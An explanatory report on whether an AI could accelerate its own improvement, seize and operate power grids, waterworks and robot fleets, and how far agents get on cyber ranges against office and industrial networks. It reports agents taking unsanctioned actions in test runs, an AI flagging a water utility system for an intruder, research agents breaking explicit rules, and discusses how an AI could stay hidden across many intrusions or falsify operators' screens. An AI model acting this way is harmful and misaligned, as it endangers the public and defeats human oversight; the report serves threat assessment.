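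Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested open-ended research, which company figures capture least well. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 in model credit and further credit for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would for a conference, scored them two and one out of six, and rejected both.

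The agents did all the engineering without help, but their judgement failed. They came up with ideas much like those of the human authors, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Other AI systems reviewed the work and pointed out many of the flaws, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course, although they finished with more than half of the model credit unspent. They also broke explicit rules about the length of the paper.

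Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work and might have preferred their own approach. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways. Stronger models have appeared since. The result explains how an AI can write most of a company's code while people still choose the research, and it fits METR's finding that newer models do worse on tasks that call for judgement.

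### When improvement feeds on itself

Even if AI did all the research, progress would not necessarily accelerate, because improvements also get harder to find. The outcome depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than this growing difficulty slows it down. The simplest model expresses this with one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Software efficiency doubles when developers can train a model of the same ability with half the computing. Keeping up a steady pace therefore takes 1/r doublings of research input for every doubling of efficiency.

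Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of research those chips can do. A steady pace requires 1/r doublings of research input for each doubling of efficiency, and the loop supplies one. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1. If doubling the input also doubles the speed of research at any given moment, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

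| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fifth doubling | Total for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 96 months | 15.5 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 1.5 months | 1.4 years |

When r is 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than two years. Something the model leaves out, such as a limit on software efficiency, would have to stop this.

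Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at about 1, on the border between a loop that fades and one that explodes. They assume that software efficiency tripled each year while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments also roughly tripled. These inputs are uncertain. Other estimates they list for the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.5-fold for the initial training of small models, through 2.5-fold for that of the largest models, to tenfold for all methods combined. With the same growth in research input, r would be about 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1 respectively, so the loop could do anything from fading quickly to exploding.

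The main reason to expect a lower figure for AI researchers is that their experiments need chips. The estimate of 1 comes from years when staff and chips grew together, but in the loop the amount of thinking grows while the number of chips stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each input contributes in proportion to what companies spend on it, and cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing models. On those figures, doubling the thinking alone would produce about a third of a doubling in efficiency.

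But they might use the chips better. A good researcher picks more informative experiments and catches bugs before a run starts, and more efficient software lets the same chips run more trials. This helps less when a method's benefits appear only in very large models, as was apparently the case for many past improvements. A study that tried to measure how far extra thinking can replace experiments was inconclusive, so nobody knows how tight the limit is.

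Cunningham and colleagues calculate a different threshold for today's AI, which does only part of the research. The loop would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index made research and development at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7 on this index. AI's score has risen about 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit of using it was unclear, and Anthropic's engineers have reported working four times as fast with it. That implies a gain of about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

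Even 9 per cent is probably too high. The fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate, and METR found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of an Anthropic risk report, that such surveys are hard to calibrate. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent a point. But a recent rise may not show in an average over a year and a half, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is growing. In the note for METR, two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

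Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress. This does not contradict METR's redacted study of the company, since a real speed-up can be less than twofold. Fast progress also does not prove that the loop sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models the loop much as epidemiologists model the spread of a disease, finds that progress can be rapid while the effect of each improvement fades over successive development cycles. This would happen at companies that keep adding chips and staff. The loop could also become self-amplifying before anyone noticed a change in pace.

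An acceleration might also be narrow. If two parts of a training process each use half of the computing, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Any large further gain has to come from the other part. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that a computer can check easily, so models might improve a lot at optimising code without getting much better at running a waterworks. Jack Clark of Anthropic nevertheless estimated a 60 per cent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

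For now, people control the computers that the loop runs on, and they have interrupted it. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. When it restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power given to models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week, though researchers moved most of the freed chips to other models. According to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), the company's chief scientist has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules. Software that improves mainly through people's chips and decisions is some way from an AI that rewrites itself faster than anyone can respond. Large gains still take as long as the experiments and training runs that produce them, and the changes an agent can make within minutes do not alter its underlying ability.

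### Whether modified copies would stay one system

Self-modification also makes it harder for the copies of a networked AI to act as the single system that people usually imagine. If some copies rewrite their tools, they may start to send reports in a format that the others cannot read. Further training can change the shared habits that let copies of one model understand very short messages. No large network updates everywhere at once, so old and new versions would have to work together for a while, perhaps with different rules for when to open a valve.

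Software companies limit the risk of a faulty update by testing each version, releasing it to a few machines first and keeping the old version in reserve. An AI could do the same, but it would have to test thoroughly, because a hidden fault would spread to every copy that took the update. To be 95 per cent confident that a new version fails less than once in a thousand tasks, it would need about 3,000 consecutive tests without a failure. Thousands of copies could run those tests at the same time, but they would still need a month to find a fault that appears only after a month of operation, and they could not rehearse every emergency on a real water network.

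The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how readily versions of a self-modifying agent diverge. A single starting agent produced branching lines of descendants with different tools and ways of working, and two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of harmful behaviour, but they warn that if the tests leave out something people care about, such as safety, self-modification could amplify a bad tendency from one generation to the next.

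An AI with aims of its own would face the same difficulty, because its tests might leave out something it cared about. Schmidhuber's proofs would have guaranteed that each rewrite served the program's stated goal, but tests cannot guarantee this. Nobody can yet read a model's aims reliably from its weights, and OpenAI says it does not know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Human developers have not kept their models' dispositions constant either. In Anthropic's translation experiment, newer models made peace far more often than older ones. That change was mostly welcome, but an AI trying to preserve its aims might get a change it did not want.

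Such an AI might therefore refuse to build a successor that it could not check. It could also limit itself to small changes, such as training the new version on its own answers, which would probably preserve more of its habits than starting from scratch. But an AI might not care whether its aims survive, or it might accept the risk because rivals were catching up. An AI that did care would have good reason to change all its copies together and infrequently, which would make it improve more slowly than people commonly imagine.

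## Which infrastructure a networked AI could operate

However much an AI improved itself, it would still have to go through an industrial control system to open a valve in a power station or waterworks. Engineers build these systems in layers. Some layers react within milliseconds and need no outside messages, while others depend on people and office networks. What an AI could do with a plant would depend on which layers it could reach and how long it could keep control of them.

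### From the steam valve to the control room

The basic unit of these systems is the control loop, according to NIST, the American standards agency. A sensor measures something, such as the speed of a turbine. A controller, usually a small, rugged computer, compares the reading with a target called the set point and sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve or a circuit breaker. The sensor then measures the result, and the loop repeats.

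A power grid has thousands of these loops. It stores little electricity, so power stations have to match demand from second to second. When demand exceeds supply, the turbines slow down slightly and the grid's frequency falls below its normal value, which is 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. In a steam power station, the turbine's controller detects the change and opens the steam valve further, following a simple rule:

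extra output = capacity × (frequency drop ÷ normal frequency) ÷ droop

Droop is a setting that determines how strongly a power station responds to a change in grid frequency, and is often about 5 per cent. If the frequency of a European grid falls by 0.1 cycles a second (0.2 per cent), a 500-megawatt station with spare capacity adds 500 × 0.002 ÷ 0.05, or 20 megawatts. It does this without instructions from an operator or the control centre.

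The control centre manages the grid as a whole. Its supervisory software, often called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects readings from power stations and substations, displays them on screens and sends new set points or commands to open and close breakers. In NIST's example, it collects data from each site every 5 or 60 seconds. Human operators watch the screens, decide which lines to take out of service for repair and handle whatever the software can't.

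A networked AI would be better suited to the work of human operators than to that of automatic controllers. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second needs ten seconds for 500 tokens of reasoning, which is far too slow to stop a short circuit but fast enough for most control-room decisions. The AI could leave the faster work to the existing controllers.

### What outsiders can reach

Industrial control systems once ran on specialised hardware with no link to other networks. According to NIST, owners have replaced much of it with ordinary networking equipment so that managers can see production data and engineers can work remotely. The table shows the usual arrangement, though sites vary widely.

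| Layer | Its job on a grid | Usual link to the outside |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors, valves and breakers | Measure and act | Only through a controller |
| Local controllers | Keep readings near their set points | The control network, sometimes a remote maintenance link |
| Supervisory software | Shows the whole grid and sends commands | Often the company's office network |
| Office computers | Email, billing, planning | The internet |

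Some controllers are connected directly to the internet, usually because someone wanted to check them easily from home. In 2024, the security company Censys counted more than 145,000 control-system services worldwide that anyone could reach online. An outsider could command fewer than that, since many require a password and some are decoys that researchers set up. Another company, Cato Networks, counted 14,426 internet addresses that received automated requests meant for industrial controllers in late 2025, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). This figure measures how widely people are looking for controllers, not how many they found.

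Several safeguards work even if an intruder controls the supervisory software. A protective relay measures the current in a line and opens a breaker within a fraction of a second if it detects a fault. Chemical plants and refineries often have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and valves, that shuts the process down when a reading passes a fixed limit. Other safeguards are purely mechanical. A spring holds a boiler's relief valve shut until the steam pressure overcomes it, and an interlock can physically prevent someone from opening a cabinet while the power is on. Staff can also switch equipment to manual mode and operate it by hand.

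These safeguards have limits. Most modern relays are small computers whose settings engineers can change over a network, and NIST notes that some newer safety systems exchange data with the control system they are supposed to guard against. Relays also protect equipment by disconnecting it, so they may save a transformer but still leave a town without power. Remote commands can also destroy machinery, as Idaho National Laboratory showed in 2007 when it wrecked a diesel generator with a simulated cyberattack.

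### The attack on Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, intruders remotely opened breakers at more than 50 substations belonging to three Ukrainian power distributors, according to CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025). About 225,000 customers lost power. The Center for Infrastructure Protection & Homeland Security (2016) at George Mason University calls it the first publicly acknowledged power cut caused by a cyberattack. The US government later attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

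The preparation took far longer than the attack. CyOTE, an Idaho National Laboratory programme, traces the groundwork to May 2014, 19 months before the attack. Hunton's *NERC report highlights lessons learned from Ukraine electric utility cyber attack* describes about six months of undetected reconnaissance, in which the attackers learned how the control systems worked. The attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of each other. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the official American account, describes several people operating the breakers remotely and then disabling computers and other equipment, apparently to slow the recovery.

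Operators nevertheless restored power within hours. SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, report that the attack forced operators to switch to manual mode. The attackers had damaged the systems that controlled the breakers, but the lines and transformers still worked, so staff could restore the supply without the software. Two months later, when CISA published its account, all three companies were still running under constraints.

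Even if each customer was a household of three, fewer than 2 per cent of Ukraine's more than 40 million people lost power. A larger attack could do more damage because failures spread. NIST gives the example of a broken radio link that leads to the shutdown of a large generator, which upsets the balance of the grid and causes a wide blackout. The blackout then affects refineries, pipelines and water treatment.

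An AI could probably shorten the months of preparation, and many copies could study many companies at once, but staff could still close breakers by hand. To keep a country without power, an attacker would have to destroy equipment that takes a long time to replace, or attack again each time the power came back, and each new attack would give the defenders more evidence of how the intruders got in.

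### Running a plant for months

An AI that took over a grid in order to use it would have to keep the frequency steady and the equipment working, neither of which the attackers in Ukraine had to do. The AI would need five things, and access to the control system would give it only part of the first two.

The AI would need detailed knowledge of each site. Two waterworks with the same model of pump may have different pipes and different river water, and their staff may work around old faults in different ways. An AI could read a site's drawings and logs in minutes, but the drawings may be out of date, and the staff know some things that were never written down.

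A networked AI would need accurate sensors, because it can't go and look at the equipment itself. Suppose a plant has 2,000 instruments and each develops a fault once in 20 years on average. That makes 100 faults a year, or about two a week. The AI could catch many of them by comparing neighbouring readings, but someone would have to clean or replace the faulty instruments. Until then, the AI would be working with less information.

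An AI operating a coal power station would depend on a mine, a railway and the people who run them. A 1,000-megawatt station that turns 38 per cent of the coal's heat into electricity burns about 9,500 tonnes a day, roughly a large trainload. A gas-fired station depends on a pipeline and its compressors. Solar and hydroelectric plants need no fuel deliveries. Waterworks need electricity and treatment chemicals.

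The AI would also need spare parts and repair crews. A large transformer can take two years or more to arrive, so an operator has to order it well before the old one fails, and moving it into place takes cranes and special vehicles. Storms bring down power lines however good the software is. An AI with willing human crews could manage all this by phone and email, as a utility's managers largely do now. An AI that had broken in could not count on those crews, because the company would disconnect its systems as soon as it found it had lost control of them.

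An attack on a food producer is a small example of how much harder it can be to restore a system than to break it. Help Net Security reports that an intruder destroyed the refrigeration compressors of an Israeli food producer in 2026. Engineers then spent most of a week rebuilding the system, because the new compressors did not match the old ones and the rest had to be reworked to fit them. Both the intruder and the engineers needed to understand refrigeration, but the engineers also needed replacement compressors, gas and several days on site.

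### Where AI already controls equipment

Infrastructure automation is old, but most of it does not use AI. A simple arithmetic rule opens a steam valve, and grid operators have long used conventional software to choose which power stations to run. AI programs that learn from data have taken over a few narrow control tasks.

The best-known example of AI operating infrastructure is the cooling of data centres. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind first built a program that recommended settings to the operators. In 2018 DeepMind reported that a newer version was controlling the cooling directly at several Google sites. Every five minutes the program took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose those that would use the least energy within safety limits. The local control system checked each choice before carrying it out. The savings in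 cooling energy rose from about 12 per cent to about 30 per cent over several months as the program learned from more data. Operators set the limits and could take back control at any time.

In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let an AI program that learns control a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days. It adjusted valves to keep liquid levels steady and the product within specification while making good use of waste heat. Conventional controllers had failed to do this job, and operators had been doing it by hand. The plant adopted the program permanently the following year, but only for that part of the plant, and staff looked after everything else.

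On power grids, AI has mostly advised people or helped them plan. In 2025 PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, began working with Google on AI tools to process applications to connect new power stations faster. An error in that work delays a project or wastes an engineer's time. Live operation is riskier because a mistake could cut off a city's power within seconds.

None of these programs has human-level cognition, and none could do another's job. The data-centre program, for example, couldn't control distillation. But a general AI could use them as a human operator does, by setting targets and watching the results, so it wouldn't have to replace them. It is harder to say whether owners would allow that. In December 2025 American agencies and their counterparts in six allied countries published guidance on AI in industrial control, which ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Release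 Guidance on Securing AI-Integrated OT* summarises. The guidance mentions language models and AI agents among the tools that operators are adopting, and calls for human oversight and plans for dealing with failures. The US Department of Energy has also built a testbed where utilities can compare how models behave under attack before connecting them to energy systems.

This caution has a technical basis. DeepMind's program could choose only among settings within fixed limits, so at worst its choices were wasteful. A general agent is useful because it can do things nobody listed in advance, but that also makes it harder to limit. An owner can solve this by letting the agent change only a few set points, but then it runs much less of the plant.

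### How far agents get into simulated networks

An AI without the owner's permission would have to break in. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this ability with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to take over. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a company's office network. A complete attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

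In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

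A second range, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant to infrastructure. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

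Both ranges were easier than real networks because the agent started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore built a harder range called Zero Energy, another simulated office network but with much stronger protection and no planted route for the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took over the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

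The result has several caveats, most of which AISI lists. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no person or AI was responding to the intrusion. One standard protection did not work in the simulation, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warns against concluding that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But it also thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

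Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation from three months earlier, showed that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not show that it could successfully attack fully hardened ones. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the evaluators used different targets and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Together they suggest that good protection still matters but that the level required is rising quickly.

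The test closest to real infrastructure took place in a laboratory in Virginia, where the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton built a mock factory with real controllers, operator screens, a motor and a robot arm. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), two leading models achieved their goals in all eight scenarios. In one, they got from the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. In another, they found and moved the robot arm within minutes. They could also change what appeared on the operators' screens, and an operator who sees normal readings has no reason to intervene.

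People gave these models general directions and had to approve every intrusion and physical action, so the tests measured speed and skill more than independence. Some defences slowed or blocked the models. In one test, they couldn't start a motor remotely because it was set to local control. In other cases, the models got around the defences. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and so has an interest in alarming results, but its findings are consistent with AISI's.

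| Test | Target | Best result | Main difference from a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Office network | 6 of 10 attempts | No defenders |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | 3 of 10 attempts | No defenders |
| Zero Energy | Hardened office network | Every completed run | Nobody responding |
| Booz Allen's laboratory | Real industrial equipment | All eight scenarios | People approved risky steps |

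All four tests ended once the agent had gained control or moved something. None required an agent to keep a process running safely for even a day, so they are evidence about disruption, not sustained operation.

Agents have also acted outside simulations. In 2026, some entered real organisations' systems without authorisation, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 AISI test runs that same month.

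### Attacks outside the laboratory

Cyberattacks with physical effects are still rare. The security vendor Waterfall counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. Help Net Security, drawing on a review by the security company Kaspersky, attributes this mainly to attackers' lack of knowledge. Sending a command to a controller has been easy for years, but knowing which command will break a particular machine takes an engineer's understanding. In the same quarter as the attack on the Israeli food producer, researchers analyzed a program meant to sabotage Israeli water plants. A coding mistake would have made it delete itself before doing any harm, and its makers had not finished the part meant to operate the equipment.

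AI could make this knowledge much easier to get. A model trained on thousands of engineering manuals can explain equipment to someone who has never seen it. In a similar case, an intruder at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, used Claude and GPT models. Claude identified a system connected to the plant's controls as a valuable target, apparently before the intruder had shown any interest in it. Good passwords stopped the attempt to get in. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* reports that the AI sped up the intruder's work but added no new techniques, according to the industrial security company Dragos.

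In the Monterrey case, the AI supplied the understanding that the intruder lacked, but an ordinary precaution still stopped the attack. The intrusion took place in early 2026, though, with models much weaker than those that later took over Zero Energy. The NCSC expects open models, which people can run without a developer's safeguards, to reach Astra's level of cyber ability during 2027.

An operator would also need more than general engineering knowledge. It could learn from any refrigeration manual what destroys a compressor, but not why the third compressor at a particular factory has to start before the second. Keeping the food frozen depends on such details, even though an attacker can often ignore them.

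### One controller for many different plants

The variety of infrastructure has long protected it. In Head Topics' *爆増するサイバー攻撃、魔の手はITだけでなく「OT」にも 元米軍のセキュリティ専門家が警鐘*, Dragos's chief executive says that from the 1980s until about 2021, equipment differed so much between countries and industries that attackers had to design each physical attack separately. A substation in Washington and one in Tokyo, for example, used different equipment and communicated in different ways. By this argument, a single AI could not run or wreck the world's infrastructure with one plan.

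A networked AI would weaken the protection that varied equipment provides, even if the equipment stayed just as varied. A human team that needs six months to study one utility would need 500 years to study a thousand of them in turn, but a thousand copies of the AI could study them all at the same time. The AI would need more computing power to handle the variety, instead of more time. Extra copies could not supply information that nobody has recorded or access that an owner has cut off.

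Working on so many targets would also make the AI easier to discover. If each intrusion independently had a 1 per cent chance of exposing the whole campaign, the chance of staying hidden would be about 37 per cent (0.99^100) after 100 intrusions and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. These figures only illustrate how the risk grows, because the real risk per intrusion is unknown and the intrusions would not be independent. An AI could reduce the risk by striking everywhere within minutes, as the attackers in Ukraine did at three companies. That would suit disrupting a grid, but not running one secretly for months.

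Infrastructure is also becoming less varied. Factories and utilities buy controllers from the same few manufacturers, connect them with standard networking equipment and increasingly send their data through cloud platforms, some of which can send commands back. A flaw in a popular product can therefore affect many sites at once. According to TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware*, American agencies warned in August 2026 that attackers were using AI-generated malware against one widely used family of controllers in energy, water and farming. A month earlier, an attack hit the control equipment of 30 community water systems in Minnesota.

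Standardized equipment helps an attacker more than it helps an operator, though. Someone who finds a flaw in one brand of controller may be able to stop a thousand pumps that use it. But to run the thousand waterworks those pumps belong to, the intruder would also need to know what each pump does and have a crew to maintain each waterworks.

The most realistic way for a networked AI to come to operate infrastructure at scale is for owners to install it themselves. A manufacturer could offer an AI operator to its customers, whose engineers would connect it to their plants, correct its mistakes and tell it about the quirks of their equipment. After a few years, one model might be running thousands of sites, with far better information than any intruder could steal and with crews who routinely followed its instructions. The main obstacles are the AI's reliability and the willingness of owners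 and regulators to trust it. An AI that advises operators or adjusts set points within limits is realistic now. One that does most of a control room's work under supervision could be realistic within several years, but unattended operation would require much better performance in rare emergencies.

An AI in that position could cause a more serious failure than the one in Ukraine, as easily by making the same mistake at many plants as by being hostile. Recovery would depend on whether the plants still had manual controls and people who knew how to use them. A company whose AI has worked well for five years may see little reason to keep paying for either. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) similarly warns that people trained to make repairs might be in short supply after an attack if robots had taken over much of their work. Regulators could require utilities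 to keep the manual controls and to practise running without the AI for a day or two each year, much as hospitals test their emergency generators.

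## What robots an AI could direct today, and how well they work

A networked AI running a waterworks would need a person or a machine to change a worn pump seal. Millions of robots already work in factories, warehouses and homes, but almost all do one narrow job, and few could reach the pump, let alone open it.

### The robots in use

Most of the robots that do heavy work are industrial arms. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, puts their number at 5 million in 2025, more than double the figure seven years earlier. IFR uses the international standard definition of an industrial robot, which its *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* gives as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". Reprogrammable means that engineers can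 give the arm a new job, not that it can work one out itself. A typical welding arm repeats stored movements, so if someone moved the car body ten centimetres to the left, the arm might weld in the wrong place.

Service robots are more mobile but usually weaker. According to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), companies bought almost 250,000 of them in 2025, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. Households bought about 34.2 million. These totals cover only the 238 suppliers in IFR's sample, so actual sales were higher.

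Driverless taxis are among the few robots that work in public among strangers, though they can't pick up objects. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the fleet of Waymo, the American market leader, at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026. Waymo's taxis completed about 1.5 million rides in California alone in September 2026, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

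Drones are harder to count because armies and hobbyists own so many. Ukrainian officials said their country made more than two million in 2024, though many were weapons that fly only once.

Humanoid robots are rare. IFR counts about 7,000 full-size ones (taller than 140 centimetres) sold in 2025, excluding consumer and military models. That is one for every 700 industrial robots in operation. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) quotes IFR's secretary general as saying that many did no productive work. Research institutions bought some, and companies used others to generate training data. Carmakers were testing them in single or sometimes double digits per plant.

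| Robots | Number | Typical work | Usual link to the outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arms | 5 million in use | Repeating a programmed movement | Factory network, sometimes remote maintenance |
| Professional service robots | Almost 250,000 sold in 2025 | Moving goods, guiding visitors, cleaning floors | The owner's fleet software |
| Home robots | 34.2 million sold in 2025 | Household chores such as vacuuming | Phone app and the maker's servers |
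| Waymo taxis | About 4,000 in use | Carrying passengers | Trip orders, advice and software updates |
| Full-size humanoids | About 7,000 sold in 2025 | Research, data collection and trials | Often a remote human operator |

There seems to be no reliable count of how many robots accept commands from outside the building they work in, though the number is probably rising. Process Online's *IFR predicts the top five global robotics trends for 2026* describes a push to connect the systems that control robots to company computer networks, so that the two can exchange data in real time. But a robot that shares data doesn't necessarily accept outside commands. For example, a factory may let a maintenance firm read the temperature of an arm's motors without letting it move the arm.

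### Why a distant AI can't work the motors

Robots that can do varied work usually have several layers of software running at different speeds. When a humanoid has to replace a filter, for example, a large model, which could run in a data centre, divides the job into steps such as "open the cabinet". A robot foundation model, trained on images, language and recorded robot motion, turns each step and the camera views into movements. Below that, fast control loops correct the position and force at each joint.

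Helix 02, a system that the American company Figure announced in January 2026, controls a robot through three layers. The slowest interprets the scene and the instruction. The middle layer sets targets for the joints 200 times a second, and the fastest keeps the robot balanced by making corrections 1,000 times a second.

A distant computer can keep up with only the slowest of these layers. The best recent figures on delay come from driverless vehicles, whose makers employ people to assist them remotely. For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven American companies how long a message takes to travel between vehicle and helper. Most reported averages were between 100 and 300 milliseconds one way, and the longest worst case was 500. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. At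 150 milliseconds each way, a remote computer's reply would reach the robot 300 milliseconds after the event, even if the computer processed the message instantly.

| Layer | Rate | Time for one step | Steps that pass in 300 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Once every few seconds | Seconds | Less than one |
| Movement | 200 a second | 5 milliseconds | 60 |
| Balance and force | 1,000 a second | 1 millisecond | 300 |

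A glass that slips out of a robot's grip falls 44 centimetres in 300 milliseconds, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about four metres in that time. Better networks would reduce delays only up to a point, because a signal in optical fibre takes one millisecond to travel 100 kilometres and back. A computer that had to answer within one millisecond would need to be much closer than 100 kilometres, because the computing and the network equipment take time too.

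The boundary between goals and motor commands is less sharp than in the table. π0.5, a robot foundation model from the American start-up Physical Intelligence, produces a second of movement at a time, as a batch of 50 sets of joint positions. A robot can carry out one batch while a computer elsewhere prepares the next. In 2025 the company reported a method that coped with delays of more than 300 milliseconds, even when the robot was lighting a match. A central AI could therefore guide an arm through a slow task in a room where nothing else moves. It couldn't keep a humanoid from falling after a trip, because the correction would arrive too late.

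A networked AI could get around the delay by putting a smaller model in each robot or on a computer in the same building. A robot that depends entirely on a distant model stops being useful when the link fails. Carrying its own model would let it keep working, though possibly on outdated orders.

### Fleets under central control

Amazon runs one of the largest robot fleets. In many of its warehouses, low wheeled robots drive under shelves, lift them and carry them to people who pick out the goods. Central software records what each shelf holds, assigns a robot to fetch it and plans routes that keep the robots out of each other's way. Each robot steers and brakes itself. In July 2025 Amazon said it had deployed its millionth robot, the fleet worked at more than 300 sites, and a new AI model for directing traffic would cut the robots' travel time by 10 per cent.

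Coordination on this scale is easier than it sounds because robots in different warehouses never have to avoid each other. Each warehouse can manage its own traffic, and head office only has to decide what goes where. The buildings also make the work easier because they have flat floors, a few standard kinds of shelves, and fences that keep people out of the areas where the simplest robots drive. A networked AI could direct such a fleet by giving orders to the existing software, much as a warehouse manager does, though the robots would still be limited to moving shelves.

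Waymo's cars carry the software that drives them because they can't rely on a building designed around them. When a car meets something ambiguous, it can send a question to a remote worker, who can look through the car's outside cameras and then choose a lane or propose a path (Tangermann, *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*). The answer usually comes within seconds, the car keeps making its own decisions while it waits, and its software can reject the advice (Business Day, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026). According to Waymo, the car usually resolves the question by itself.

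None of the seven companies would tell the senator's office how often people help their vehicles, but Waymo's own figures limit how much help its cars could be getting. In February 2026, about 70 remote workers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Together they worked about 11,760 hours a week, while the fleet gave more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the workers were never idle, they spent less than two minutes on each ride on average. Waymo's cars therefore do nearly all of the driving, but a ride could still include several short requests for help.

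Relying on remote workers causes trouble when many cars need help at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but some first sent a request for a remote worker to confirm. There were so many requests that a backlog formed and cars blocked the streets. A networked AI could avoid the backlog by running more copies of itself to answer requests. This work is done on a screen, so it suits current models better than driving does.

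An AI that took over the advisers' workstations would have limited control of the cars. At Waymo, only a special American team can make a stopped car move, for a short distance at 3 kilometres an hour, and Waymo said in February that the team had never done this outside training. But Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles (16 kilometres) an hour. Many of the companies' cars should also pull over if they can't reach a helper in time, so cutting the connection would tend to stop a fleet.

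The cars can reject bad advice, but they don't always do so. The senator's report cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote worker gave the car wrong information. This was a single incident, and the worker's mistake was presumably honest, but the car's software should have caught it.

### How well robots handle unfamiliar work

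Robots are much less reliable at repair, cleaning and assembly, which require touching things in the right way, than at driving, which requires avoiding contact. To build a robot foundation model, developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text. People then operate robots by remote control while a computer records the camera views and the movements, and the model learns to predict the movements from the views. Such recordings are much scarcer than text. Generalist AI said in November 2025 that it had collected 270,000 hours of them, about 135 years of full-time work for one person.

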